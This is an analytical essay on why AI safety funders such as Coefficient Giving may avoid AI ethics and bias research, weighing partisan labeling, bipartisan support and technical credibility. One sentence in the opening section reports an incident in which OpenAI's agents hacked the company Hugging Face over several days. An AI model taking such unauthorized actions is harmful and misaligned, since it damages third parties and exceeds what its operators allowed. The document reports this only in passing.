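# Political and credibility reasons for AI safety funders to avoid AI ethics work

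## The two fields, their funders and the motives in question

AI ethics and AI safety are fields of research and advocacy that deal with harm from artificial intelligence. AI ethics covers bias, fairness, accountability and other harms of AI systems already in use. AI safety covers catastrophic harm from advanced AI, such as loss of human control or the use of AI to kill on a mass scale. A small group of philanthropies supplies most of the charitable money for safety work, and they have given little to research on bias and fairness. Some explanations for this are political and reputational: the funders saw such research as left-wing, expected to lose Republican support in the United States if they funded it, and wanted machine-learning researchers to respect safety work as science. Whether funders held these motives is a separate question from whether the motives changed any grants, and from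 whether keeping a distance from ethics work brought the support they wanted.

In a well-known AI ethics project published in 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru audited commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph of their face. The programs made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) cites the audit as an example of research on algorithmic bias.

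On the safety side, a good example is "debate", which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018 as a way to supervise an AI system that knows more than its supervisor. The system gives an answer, a second system (usually a copy of the first) criticizes the answer, and the first defends it. A person who could not have checked the answer directly can still judge who won, and the developer uses that judgment to supervise the system.

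Researchers dispute both labels. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that a project belongs to AI safety whenever it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, which would include work on bias, privacy and misinformation. They think many safety researchers would accept that definition if asked, even though in practice the same researchers often treat work on bias as marginal. If the definition is right, a funder that leaves bias out of its "AI safety" program has chosen a narrower scope than the term implies.

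Timing does not separate the fields well either. *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (Häggström, 2024) recommends dropping the terms "near-term" and "long-term", because many experts now expect the dangerous systems within years. Safety researchers have also begun to study harm that has already happened. For example, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, a safety laboratory, helped investigate an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the company Hugging Face over several days.

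*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) has the best count of the overlap, based on 6,442 papers on either subject from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. By keyword, 2,874 papers matched only safety terms, 2,959 only ethics terms, and 609 (9.5%) both. While 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field, 51% of researchers with at least two papers in the set had work in both fields by this measure. The true share who do both kinds of work is probably lower, because one stray term is enough for a paper to match both. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 3,550 papers and found that bias in automated decisions was the most frequent specific risk on the ethics side. It also found that both fields study how to explain a model's output, whether benchmarks (standard tests of AI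 systems) measure what they should, and how people get a model to ignore its restrictions. A grant for any of these topics could count as safety or ethics funding, so any total for "ethics funding" depends on how one classifies the shared topics.

### Who pays

Most philanthropic money for AI safety passes through Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It advises donors and directs their grants, and its main source of money is Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest from a grant platform, puts Coefficient's giving in this area at $409 million in 2025, about 72% of the roughly $566 million given by all the funders it lists. In 2026, the listed funders are expected to give roughly $1.85 billion, including $1 billion from Coefficient, or about 54%. Coefficient's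 share is falling because other funders are growing, among them the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI ($250 million expected), and Longview Philanthropy, an adviser to wealthy donors ($200 million).

These sums are rough. Manifund calls many of its numbers best guesses and counts some money twice when one funder gives to another, but the direction is clear. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports $168 million for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024, $351 million in 2025, and a pace of more than $1 billion in 2026. The largest AI safety grant Coefficient Giving has made, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new research organization led by Geoffrey Irving, who helped invent debate as a safety technique.

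Fewer people decide how the money is spent than the number of organizations suggests. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommends grants on catastrophic risk, and for years it did so for one donor, Jaan Tallinn. Moskovitz joined him in 2026 and, according to Manifund, is paying $29.0 million of the main round's $63.1 million. The donor base is broadening somewhat. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures in 2025, across all its causes. Still, if two or three donors and a few dozen grantmakers worry about politics, that could shape much of a field's budget. *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, by Campos and Schiff, treats this dependence as a weakness in itself and cites the scandal around Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire who also donated to the field.

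Different foundations fund much of the ethics work. In October 2025 ten of them, including Ford, MacArthur, Mozilla and Omidyar, announced Humanity AI, a five-year, $500 million program, according to MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*. That averages $100 million a year, which also has to cover the arts, labor, education and security. Broadband Breakfast's *Philanthropic Giants Unite on $500 Million Ethical AI Effort* (2025) described Ford by its social-justice work and MacArthur by its support for climate and criminal-justice reform. Conservatives who knew nothing about fairness research could guess its politics from these funders.

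### How an issue comes to belong to a party

Political scientists would call that guess a small instance of partisan coding, the process by which an issue comes to be seen as belonging to one party, so that supporters of the other reject it. This happens largely through elite cues, which are signals from politicians or other prominent figures that supporters use to learn their side's position. New and difficult issues are the most susceptible because people depend on the news media for information about them, according to *A Rare Moment of Cross-Partisan Consensus*, a study of the response to COVID-19 in Canada. *Understanding Public Opinion in Debates over Biomedical Research* explains that where party leaders openly disagree, college-educated Republicans and Democrats tend to be further apart than less educated ones because they are better at recognizing the cues.

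American school standards show the process at work. Louisiana, like most states, adopted the Common Core, a shared set of standards for reading and mathematics, in 2010 and without controversy. Its Republican governor, Bobby Jindal, supported the standards at first, then turned against them and joined a lawsuit. In 2015 a survey of the state's residents described the standards to everyone in the same words but gave the name "Common Core" in only one version of the question. Education Next's *Partisanship and Public Opinion on the Common Core* (2015) reports the result:

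| Version of the question | Democrats in support | Republicans in support |
|---|---|---|
| Without the name | 72% | 71% |
| With the name | 57% | 22% |

The same thing can happen on the left. Education Next's *Political Polarization Needlessly Divides the Public on Common Core and NCLB* (2014) describes a 2007 poll about renewing No Child Left Behind, a school-testing law from George W. Bush's presidency. Democratic support for renewing the law with at most minor changes was 69% when the question didn't name it and 48% when it did, while Republican support hardly differed.

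AI safety funders fear that "AI safety" could become such a name. But the Louisiana case only weakly supports keeping away from progressive causes as a remedy, because the Common Core had a Republican governor's support there at the start and he still changed his mind.

### Three motives and what each predicts

The three motives concern different audiences, and they would leave different marks on a list of grants.

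A safety funder may avoid ethics work for fear of a progressive label. If it pays for research on racial or gender bias, conservatives may label the whole safety field "woke AI", their term for systems or rules that they see as imposing progressive views. A funder with this fear should avoid work on race and gender but not politically neutral ethics topics, such as the reliability of benchmarks or the origin of training data. It might fund a study of unequal error rates if the title presented it as robustness research. It should also have grown more careful once "woke AI" became a slogan. Evidence against this motive would include equal neglect of neutral and left-associated topics, neglect that began before conservatives took much interest in AI, or open support from the same donors for other causes that conservatives dislike.

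The second motive is a wish for support from legislators in both parties. Evidence for it should appear in policy grants, in the form of money for right-of-center policy work (the funders' own loose phrase for policy groups and advocacy with a conservative identity), grantees who have worked for Republicans as well as Democrats, and arguments that grantees have tried out on both parties. Funders should be much less cautious about technical research and grants outside the United States. If all the policy money went to one side, that would be strong evidence against this motive.

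A funder that wants support from both parties could pay for fairness research to please Democrats and for conservative groups to please Republicans. Wanting bipartisan support is a reason to avoid fairness research only if the funder also believes that fairness grants lose more support on the right than they gain on the left, a claim about voters and politicians that surveys can partly test.

Technical credibility means that machine-learning researchers take safety seriously as a scientific field, and it need not involve political parties. Early safety organizations had reason to want it. Campos and Schiff relay the criticism that only a minority of people at two of the first such organizations, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute, had a background in technical AI research. A funder with this motive would favor established laboratories, problems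 that can be studied by experiment, and papers at the main conferences. It would be as wary of speculative essays about superintelligence as of activism.

A funder who wants technical respect should have no objection to mathematical research on fairness. Roytburg and Miller counted 2,959 ethics papers, while Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found only 1,770 in the full proceedings of the two main ethics conferences, so many must have appeared at general machine-learning and language-processing venues. The wish for technical respect should therefore hurt only the part of the ethics field whose calls for justice or inclusion engineers find hard to turn into changes to a model. Credibility would be a poor explanation of funders' choices if they turned down fairness projects with sound experiments but paid for safety work without any.

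### Rival explanations and kinds of evidence

Three other explanations for a small fairness budget involve neither party politics nor reputation. Funders may judge the stakes of safety to be higher. The neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton takes this view, calling machines that might replace humanity "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination" (quoted by Häggström). Funders may also prefer neglected problems, or hostility between the fields may keep applicants and grantmakers apart.

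A small budget is consistent with all of these motives, so its size can't show which one explains it. Changes over time are more informative. Safety's neglect was a natural reason to fund it in 2015, when very few philanthropists thought seriously about the risks of rapid AI progress, as Coefficient Giving's chief executive recalls. Meanwhile, according to Campos and Schiff, ethics was becoming a standard part of government and corporate AI strategies. Safety philanthropy now exceeds a billion dollars a year, so the argument from neglect needs new evidence, though a full comparison would have to include what universities, governments and companies spend on ethics. Hostility is harder to assess from grant lists because researchers who regard safety as a distraction may never apply. Häggström, who places himself mostly on the safety side, finds that calls for the other field to step back come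 overwhelmingly from ethics researchers.

The chief executive's remark about neglect deserves weight as a stated reason, but a funder that feared a partisan label would have cause not to say so, because the admission could itself invite attack. Public documents that don't mention a political motive are therefore weak evidence against one, and a candid internal memo would be much better evidence than mission statements.

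Outsiders often have to infer funders' motives from their conduct. Campos and Schiff do something close to this when they suggest that the safety movement's social ties to AI executives may limit its ability to fund work hostile to the industry. Such an inference is sound only if the conduct forms a pattern that rival explanations do not predict equally well.

Ethics researchers could have lost funding without anyone at a foundation meaning to avoid them or considering how Republicans would react. Campos and Schiff describe how the safety movement framed AI risk early on as a set of technical problems, which affected who seemed relevant to solving them. If the problem calls for advanced computer science, a sociologist who studies discrimination looks like the wrong person to fund.

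## The argument for keeping apart, and the replies to it

Some AI safety advocates want to keep their distance from ethics work because they want votes from both parties and fear being labeled progressive. They argue that conservatives will reject both safety and ethics if they come to see them as one movement, and that it is hard to win a party's support for an issue it has already rejected.

In October 2025 a writer made most of this case in an online post for effective altruists, whose movement uses quantitative reasoning to try to do the most good and gave AI safety much of its early money and talent. The writer calls AI ethics "left-coded" and thinks association with it is one of the most likely ways for safety to become a partisan issue soon. The writer advises safety advocates not to join the ethics movement, but also not to appear to oppose it or compete with it for attention. The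 writer claims no expertise on how issues become partisan and used language models to find and summarize the research, so the post is more useful as a statement of the argument than as evidence for it.

A 2026 essay on LessWrong, an online forum popular with safety researchers, asks for stricter discipline. *AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause* opens with an astronomer who discovers an asteroid with a 50% chance of hitting Earth in 2035 and posts about zoning reform between television appearances. Her posts would lead people to doubt her warning. The author separates the politics that safety can't do without, such as licensing, treaties and rules on computing power, from "hobby politics", which includes opinions on immigration, feminism and housing. The author argues that each hobby opinion uses up credibility the whole movement shares.

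The essay never mentions bias research, and it isn't obvious that the rule covers such work. Bias in AI systems plainly has some bearing on AI, while zoning has none on asteroids. Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend a broad definition of AI safety that already includes bias. A donor who accepts that definition could agree with the whole essay and still fund fairness research.

### How a label would spread

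Much of the argument depends on the claim that a label passes from one group to another. *You're an AI expert not an influencer*, another piece of advice to safety advocates, gives an invented political example. Steve, an AI expert, publishes an "Anti-Worm" opinion and later wants to talk to Pro-Worm leaders about the risk of extinction. AI companies can show those leaders his remarks on worms instead of answering what he says about AI. If Steve is prominent enough, the companies can also use those remarks against colleagues who never expressed a view on worms.

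Max Winga, who argues for the same restraint, believes this has already happened. He blames experts who strayed into partisan politics for the US Department of War's attack on the AI company Anthropic as "woke". He also thinks technical safety research has suffered because so much effort went into stopping AI systems from "saying bad words", which in his view has almost nothing to do with controlling a superintelligence. The second complaint is close to the case against ethics work. But companies have commercial reasons to stop their products from insulting customers, and would have done so whatever philanthropies funded. Even if a foundation rejected every fairness proposal, conservatives could still blame "safety" for limits on what chatbots say.

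Grants also attract less notice than opinions on social media. Hardly anyone outside a university knows who paid for its study of error rates. For such a grant to lose a safety bill a vote, an opponent has to find the grant, connect it with the bill and use it to change the mind of a legislator who might have voted yes. A well-funded opponent could do this, but it takes more steps than Steve's post needs to reach a Pro-Worm leader. Neither the 2025 post nor the LessWrong essay discusses grants.

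The claim that labels last has better support. In the Louisiana survey, the words "Common Core" turned most Republicans against standards that they otherwise liked. Politicians also remember failed bills, and in *The Flood* the AI policy commentator Anton Leicht considers what they will learn from the failure of one that he thinks was never likely to pass. He suggests that a politician who cares about safety but disagrees with most safety advocates about privacy or copyright, for example, may decide against proposing anything new after watching such episodes. A bill that fails badly can therefore leave later bills with fewer allies.

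### When an issue leaves the experts' hands

The 2025 post uses a theory from the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones to explain what partisanship would do to policy. True, Jones and Baumgartner (2006) observe in *Punctuated-Equilibrium Theory* that policy in most areas changes little from year to year, but now and then changes a great deal at once. Legislatures can't attend to every issue at the same time, so they leave most issues to small groups of committee members, officials and lobbyists, which political scientists call policy subsystems. The members of a subsystem share an understanding of the problem and tend to correct for disturbances, much as a thermostat does. This negative feedback keeps changes small.

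Occasionally, party leaders take up an issue, newspapers describe it in new moral terms, and people who used to ignore it join the argument. Feedback then becomes positive, meaning each change attracts more attention and makes the next more likely. Baumgartner and Jones, in *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics*, give Medicare as an example of the large changes that can result. Congress created Medicare, the public health insurance program for older Americans, in 1965.

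According to the 2025 post, if AI safety escapes in this way, a hostile party could do disastrous damage to safety rules. The theory supports the claim that the change could be large, but it gives much less reason to expect a bad one, since Medicare was a victory for the people who campaigned for it. Advocates who want a licensing system or an international treaty can't expect much from a subsystem that makes small adjustments. Where few safety laws exist, a sudden change would destroy little, although a hostile majority could still forbid new laws.

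The post also conflates wide public attention with conflict between parties, though the theory allows an issue to have the first without the second. This matters because AI may no longer be an issue that only experts handle. *The AI safety movement needs normies*, an April 2026 article in Transformer, a publication that covers AI, says that safety advocates for years preferred private contact with researchers, executives and policymakers to public campaigning. They did so partly because they feared that publicity would set off a race to build superintelligence.

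By the time of the article, a network of political committees backed by investors and AI executives had reported raising more than $75 million, and Senator Bernie Sanders was among the leaders of a populist campaign against the industry. Someone had thrown a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The 2025 post lists dramatic events, new moral language in the media and organized movements as what pushes an issue into open politics, and AI now had some of each. It was still unclear which party would end up on which side, and Baumgartner and Jones's theory does not predict this.

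### Guns, the climate and the ozone layer

Advocates of distance rely heavily on past cases. The 2025 post uses gun control to show how far policy can move once parties fight over it. According to the post, policymakers and experts mostly treated gun control as a matter of crime and public safety before the 1980s. At its 1977 convention in Cincinnati, the National Rifle Association turned from hunting and marksmanship to defending the right to bear arms. Gun control later became a partisan issue, and laws across the country moved in opposite directions, with some letting people carry guns without a permit and others letting courts take guns from people they judge dangerous.

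The gun control case is a weak warning about allies. The change began inside the organization that opposed gun control, and the post doesn't connect it with any other cause that supporters of gun control had taken up. They could have avoided all other causes and still faced the same opponent. Even a thoroughly partisan issue can leave room for some agreement, since the post also mentions that voters in both parties still favor some limits, such as a ban on gun purchases by people under domestic-violence restraining orders.

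*AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause* uses climate change as its main case. The climate movement appealed to something nearly everyone values, a livable planet for their children, and American politics polarized over it anyway. The author gives three reasons. Industries that stood to lose money spent decades presenting climate action as a left-wing project. The proposed remedies, such as regulation and international agreements, resembled what the left already wanted. Climate activists also took up one unrelated cause after another, which convinced skeptical Republicans that supporting climate action meant accepting the other causes too.

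Only the third reason involves association, and the essay offers no way to tell how much it contributed. The other two would have affected even a movement that never mentioned another cause, and both apply to AI. Safety advocates want rules for some of the world's richest companies, which can afford to fight back. The author would probably answer that this makes discipline more important, because a rich opponent will use whatever it finds. That is reasonable, but it means that association makes the trouble worse rather than causing it.

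One reader objected that the climate story is too American and too recent. According to this reader, almost half of prospective voters for Reform UK, a right-wing British party, support climate action. If so, a cause can keep many supporters on the right in one country after losing them in another. The same reader suggested that AI safety might divide nationalists from internationalists instead of left from right.

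The ozone layer is the hopeful case. The 2025 post says it escaped party conflict because the evidence of damage was clear and immediate, the framing was both moral and technical, and industry helped craft the solution. Advocates of AI safety can copy the framing fairly easily. They have less control over the evidence, because the catastrophes they most fear haven't happened. To strengthen the evidence, the writer proposes standard safety tests and a confidential database of incidents at AI companies, modeled on the one to which American pilots report near misses. Industry cooperation may be the hardest part to reproduce. Chemical companies could sell substitutes for the compounds that damaged ozone, but an AI company that has to delay its best model has no equally profitable substitute to sell.

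### A vote count with invented numbers

If association with ethics work costs a safety bill votes on the right, as its critics fear, while winning some on the left, whether the bill passes depends on the legislature. All the numbers in this example are invented. The first number in each sum is votes from the party friendlier to ethics work, and the second is votes from the other party.

| Legislature | Votes needed | Without association | With association |
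|---|---|---|---|
| 100 seats, 50 for each party | 60 | 40 + 25 = 65, bill passes | 45 + 10 = 55, bill fails |
| 80 seats, 60 for the friendlier party | 41 | 36 + 4 = 40, bill fails | 44 + 1 = 45, bill passes |

In the larger chamber, association gains 5 votes and loses 15. The bill had 5 votes to spare, so a net loss of 10 defeats it. In the smaller chamber, association gains 8 votes and loses 3. The bill was 1 vote short there, so a net gain of 5 passes it. A net loss doesn't always defeat a bill, since one that started with 72 votes in the larger chamber could lose 10 and still pass.

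In the 100-seat chamber, the bill needs 60 votes and the friendlier party has only 50 members, so even if all of them vote for it, it needs at least 10 votes from the other party. In the 80-seat legislature, the majority party could lose 19 of its own members and still pass the bill without help. The first resembles the US Senate, where most bills need 60 votes to end debate, and the second resembles the lower house of a state that one party dominates, such as California. Keeping a distance from AI ethics work therefore makes more sense for a funder who wants an act of Congress than for one who wants a law in a state like that.

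However, a funder that allies with the ethics movement in Sacramento will be known for it in Washington too. A state victory that makes safety look like one party's cause could lose votes in Congress, which can override state laws. But waiting is also risky, because if the 60 votes never come, a movement that gave up state laws to protect its standing in Washington will have neither state nor federal laws.

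The example also assumes that association wins votes on the left. If progressive legislators would have supported the safety bill anyway, or if they want fairness rules written into it and don't care who is allied with whom, the gain could be zero and association could only do harm. The loss could also be zero if conservatives barely notice the association.

### Would safety look left-wing anyway?

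Critics of the distancing strategy doubt that safety advocates have much influence over how the public sees them. Some effective altruists argue that the most enthusiastic supporters of AI have sided with the political right, so opposition will gather on the left, where hostility to big business and support for regulation are already common. They say another movement will lead that opposition if safety advocates don't join it. The LessWrong essay partly agrees, conceding that "regulate tech companies" sounds left-wing and that people already see AI safety as somewhat left-coded.

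If the policies produce the label, refusing to fund bias research will do little to remove it. Those who want safety funders to keep their distance reply that the parties haven't settled their positions. A defender of *AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause* listed Josh Hawley, Marsha Blackburn, Marjorie Taylor Greene and Ron DeSantis as Republicans who take the dangers of AI seriously, and noted that Donald Trump called AI "scary" and "dangerous" in 2024. Tech executives don't control the American right, as its quarrel over visas for skilled foreign workers showed. Some AI policy language, such as calls to beat China, appeals more to conservatives than to progressives, though people use it more often to justify racing ahead than to justify caution.

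The fact that some Republicans worry about AI supports keeping apart only if association with ethics work would drive them off. Hawley or DeSantis may care much more about what a bill would do to companies, children or state governments than about a foundation's other grants. The association is more likely to put off people with weak opinions, who judge an unfamiliar bill by who supports it. If there are many of them, making AI safety look slightly more left-wing could matter even though its policies already lean left.

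The defenders also have an argument from timing. Republicans hold the presidency until at least January 2029, so someone who expects dangerous AI within a few years has to persuade this government rather than wait for a friendlier one. The choice is less urgent for people who expect dangerous AI later, although a law that only one party supports is at risk of repeal when the other party wins.

### Willing supporters on the left

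Keeping apart can also turn away people who would have helped. In the comments under *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause*, one reader argued that an "allergy" to the left had already done harm by leading safety-minded people to join commercial AI laboratories, where they became "enablers" of a race. The reader thought contact with the left would have made them warier of commercial motives. A defender of the essay replied that most people at the laboratories are apolitical engineers who like interesting problems, and that much of the left thinks AI is a scam. People who believe the technology doesn't work have little reason to support laws to keep it from becoming too powerful.

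The reader replied by quoting two left-wing writers, Mike Monteiro and Sam Kriss, who mention the possible destruction of humanity. Another commenter dismissed the quotations as rhetorical flourishes in essays about cultural decline, which seems fair. Sanders is a better example. In February 2026 he met Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares at their institute in Berkeley. They are two of the best-known proponents of the view that superintelligence would kill everyone. The meeting shows that an ally can oppose the AI industry for other reasons and still take extinction seriously, though it doesn't show that a large part of the left shares Yudkowsky and Soares's view.

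Some of the disagreement is more about the risk itself than about tactics. The reader who wanted an alliance thinks AI will most likely kill everyone through a dictatorship, after a few people have used it to gain extreme power over the rest. On this view, safety research that helps the powerful control their AI systems may make matters worse, and wariness about power should be part of safety work. Since at least 2023, other supporters of an alliance have made the related argument that a handful of unaccountable companies cause both the harms that ethics researchers study and the catastrophes that safety researchers fear, so both groups should want slower development and closer public scrutiny.

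This reply is a good answer to the charge that ethics is a second cause. It is a weaker answer to the vote count, because two groups can share an opponent and still drive away a third group whose votes they need. There may also be fewer shared remedies than the argument suggests. Testing a hiring program for unequal error rates does nothing about a system that resists human control, and strict limits on who may train the largest models would not affect the hiring program. Researchers in a broad coalition may also hold back conclusions that their allies would find strange, and many claims about superintelligence sound strange to people outside the field.

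The allies in this dispute include trade unions, opponents of data centers and politicians who distrust billionaires, and few of them are bias researchers. A funder could work with any of these groups without funding research on racial or gender bias, and would still look left-wing to many conservatives. Avoiding bias research and avoiding the left are separate policies, though people on both sides of the debate often argue as if they were the same.

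### Jobs, children and data centers as a way in

Transformer presents a more practical objection. In a poll it cites, extinction ranks last among the public's worries about AI, and a protest against the AI race in San Francisco in March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. Alex McCoy, who runs work with the left at the advocacy group Humans First, told Transformer that protests will matter when they are about jobs, surveillance, children and data centers. He calls these symptoms of a disease, which he sees as a set of investors and executives who answer to nobody and want still more power. That is also what worries many people about superintelligence.

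John Sherman, the president of the AI Risk Network, cares mainly about extinction but wants to lead people to that issue by "side roads". A father worried about AI at his office and a data center near his child's school might start asking what the companies are building there. This is a plausible account of how people get involved in politics, but the article supports it only with organizers' judgment, not with any test of whether people who join over data centers go on to support rules for superintelligence. Akshyae Singh, who trains people to make videos about AI risk, complains that the safety field won't try such methods without proof that they work, which nobody can get without trying them.

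Leicht, whom Transformer also interviewed, opposes a mass movement. He worries that it would drop extinction risk, its least popular concern, to try to satisfy everyone. Data center bans and child-safety bills can attract supporters without making anyone safer from a dangerous model. He thinks AI safety's best assets are its experts' high credibility and the public's vague sympathy for regulation, and that a clumsy popular campaign could damage both. McCoy replies that Congress will act on AI regardless and will listen to whichever organized groups appear. Both may be right, since popular pressure can get a bill onto the agenda and expert credibility can affect what it contains.

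One reader of the article, who feared that the movement would become part of a left-wing "omnicause", suggested appealing to the populist right in its own terms, for example by warning that people will lose the chance to improve their lives through hard work. This compromise would suit those who want funders to keep their distance from AI ethics. Concern about jobs or children doesn't yet clearly belong to one party, and if it can lead people to care about the larger risks, a funder can appeal to it and still avoid race and gender.

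The article does mention people whom ethics researchers study, including women targeted with sexual deepfakes and content moderators in Nairobi. McCoy says movements should center those most affected because they will fight hardest. So the argument for present concerns gives some support to ethics work, most clearly to work on harm that ordinary people can see and resent. It gives much less support to a statistical study of fairness that few voters will ever hear about.

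Safety organizations do cut ties with people to protect their reputations. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, hired Sherman to lead its public engagement and parted with him a little over two weeks later, after listeners circulated clips in which he spoke of burning down AI laboratories. He said he regretted the words. Party politics played no visible part in the decision, and any organization would have reason to distance itself from talk of arson. But the case shows how quickly one person's remarks can become a problem for an employer.

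### What neutrality would require

An alliance would also require ethics groups willing to join it. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) set out the position of AlgorithmWatch, a European organization that studies the effects of automated systems. They take long-term risks seriously, but they argue that extreme claims about superintelligence get in the way of good regulation, and they want the debate to turn to accountability. People who hold that view might turn down safety money or resent the publicity that came with it. *The current AI strategic landscape*, an overview on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a more optimistic account, in which ethicists are moving toward safety concerns, safety advocates are paying more attention to social problems, and the two groups might form a united front. Both accounts rest on impressions, and both trends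 could easily be happening at once.

The neutral relationship that the 2025 post recommends is harder for a grantmaker than for a speaker. A speaker can leave the subject of bias out of a talk, but a grantmaker has to accept or reject each application, and rejecting every ethics proposal could look like hostility once applicants talked to each other. Open hostility would also be a political risk, because Democrats may conclude that AI safety is the other party's cause. One option is to judge proposals on subjects that both fields share, such as the quality of benchmarks, without asking which movement the applicant belongs to, and to leave advocacy on discrimination to foundations that already support it.

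Other measures against partisanship don't involve ethics research. The 2025 post recommends expert statements with signatories from across the political spectrum, yearly briefings for both parties, and early access to new findings for journalists of different leanings. The LessWrong essay asks safety organizations to endorse no candidates, except perhaps over AI safety itself, and to hold no institutional opinions on other subjects. It also says their public figures should keep quiet about their other causes and the movement should cultivate champions in both parties. Coefficient Giving funds several causes besides AI, so refusing grants for fairness research wouldn't be enough to meet the essay's standard.

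## What funders wrote and what they funded

Coefficient Giving put its political reasoning in writing in 2025. *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, by chief executive Alexander Berger and president Emily Oehlsen, lists the principles behind its AI grants.

One of Berger and Oehlsen's principles is that AI safety work should stay bipartisan. They think it is a mistake to treat "safety" as a partisan issue, because everyone gains from avoiding a catastrophe and because the structure of American government makes support from both parties crucial. But they don't mention bias research when they explain the principle, and they don't tell grantees to stay away from any progressive cause.

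They also do not treat bipartisanship as a reason to avoid states that one party controls. The policy proposals they find valuable include the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, a bill in Congress with sponsors from both parties, and SB 53, a California measure on safety practices at large AI developers. They want democracies to keep their lead in AI over authoritarian countries, a goal that appeals to many conservatives.

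Berger and Oehlsen say proposed rules on "smaller-scale harms" often seem too restrictive to them. They want regulation to be proportionate to the risk, and they are usually skeptical of rules that would do little about the worst cases. They don't name the harms, but discrimination by hiring or lending software would be an obvious example.

This is a judgment about policy, and someone with no fear of political labels could also think that a rule on hiring software isn't worthwhile. A funder who did fear looking progressive might avoid the rule even if they thought it was excellent. The passage is also about regulation, while most of the dispute over AI ethics funding is about research. A donor can oppose a bill on biased software and still fund a study that helps companies find and fix the bias without a law.

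The opinion is convenient, since many Republicans and most AI companies would like to hear it, but Coefficient's doubts about regulation are older than the "woke AI" slogan and extended to its own priorities. In 2020 Luke Muehlhauser, who directs its work on AI governance and policy, publicly asked whether tighter rules in the United States and Europe would reduce catastrophic risk at all. He thought they might increase it by giving an advantage to countries with lower safety standards. Someone with those doubts could easily be unconvinced by rules against lesser harms as well.

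The principle that matters most for a bias researcher is Coefficient's focus on the highest-stakes risks, such as catastrophic misuse and loss of control. A grantmaker who turns down a study of biased hiring software because the stakes are too low never has to consider how a senator would react. Bipartisanship could affect only a project whose stakes were already high enough. For example, a team might develop a way to detect hidden objectives in a model and try it out on a model with a hidden racial bias. A grantmaker who feared a progressive label might ask for another test case. Berger and Oehlsen list interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, as valuable research, and they set no such condition.

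Coefficient also aims to fund experts who disagree with it. As evidence, it cites two papers with opposing findings on whether language models help people make biological weapons, both from groups it had funded. It gave the top prize in an essay contest to a paper that strongly challenged its views on AI risk. This tolerance covers disagreement about how large the catastrophic risks are, and would not help a researcher who thinks philanthropists should worry about something else.

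### Berger's statements in 2026

Berger did not revise any of this in the annual letter that Coefficient Giving published in March 2026, which does not mention bipartisanship or bias research. He gave a non-political reason for the growth of the technical safety budget from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, spread over more than 200 grants. Berger wrote that more capable models had made safety experiments more practical, so money and people had become scarcer than good research ideas.

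Grantmakers' time was scarce too. Berger describes a choice between giving more to existing grantees and helping to start new organizations, because both take time from the same few people. That makes it easy to leave alone a field Coefficient has never worked in. He also expects that working with more donors will tempt the organization toward caution, and he wants it to keep making bets that look weird. If he is right, having more donors could make political caution more common, since each new donor has a reputation to protect.

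Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, asked Berger about reputation. Berger said that being weird is a disadvantage but that philanthropy should support causes with a strong ethical argument and no majority behind them. He thought effective altruism had "a lot of baggage" as a label, though he still believed in its goal. He does consider how outsiders see his organization, but the reputational problems he discussed came from looking strange and from effective altruism's bad press, and looking progressive did not come up.

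In the same interview, Smith raised the criticism that Silicon Valley donors neglect American democracy while it may be falling apart. Berger replied that Coefficient does spend money on the United States, and that it doesn't spend more partly because the problem is less neglected than others. Defending democracy against a Republican government is, like fairness research, a cause that many conservatives would see as left-wing and that other large foundations already support. Berger attributed the low spending to the other funders rather than to the politics. He might well give the same reason for low spending on bias research, but he wasn't asked about it.

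He was also willing to criticize a Trump administration decision. When asked about USAID, the American foreign-aid agency, he said some amazing work had been "catastrophically cut". If he had feared Republican anger above all, he would have chosen a milder word. But global health is one of Coefficient's main causes, and he may be willing to take a political risk for it that he wouldn't take for a cause he values less.

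### Good Ventures and the political right

The best-documented case of politics limiting AI safety grants involves the political right. In 2024 Good Ventures, Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation, announced that it would stop funding a handful of causes that made up less than 5% of its annual giving. It wanted to concentrate on strategies its leaders believed in and had the time and energy to engage with. Coefficient added that it would set a higher bar for grants that might take up much of Good Ventures' attention.

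According to one commenter, the causes Good Ventures withdrew from were wild animals, invertebrates such as farmed shrimp, the possible moral status of digital minds, and gene editing. The commenter did not mention research on bias, but Good Ventures had barely entered that field and so had little to withdraw.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the organization behind LessWrong, thought the limits went much further. Later in 2024 he wrote that, as far as he could tell from conversations, Coefficient did not want to fund policy work that was "even slightly right of center". He attributed this to Moskovitz, who he said was very active in the Democratic Party and did not want to be associated with the right. Habryka expected the effect to be large. A policy group that depends on Coefficient might avoid Republicans for fear of losing its budget, and that would push AI policy toward the polarization that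 safety advocates want to prevent. Habryka had inside contacts but also a grievance, because his own organization had lost Coefficient's support, and he described parts of his account as speculation.

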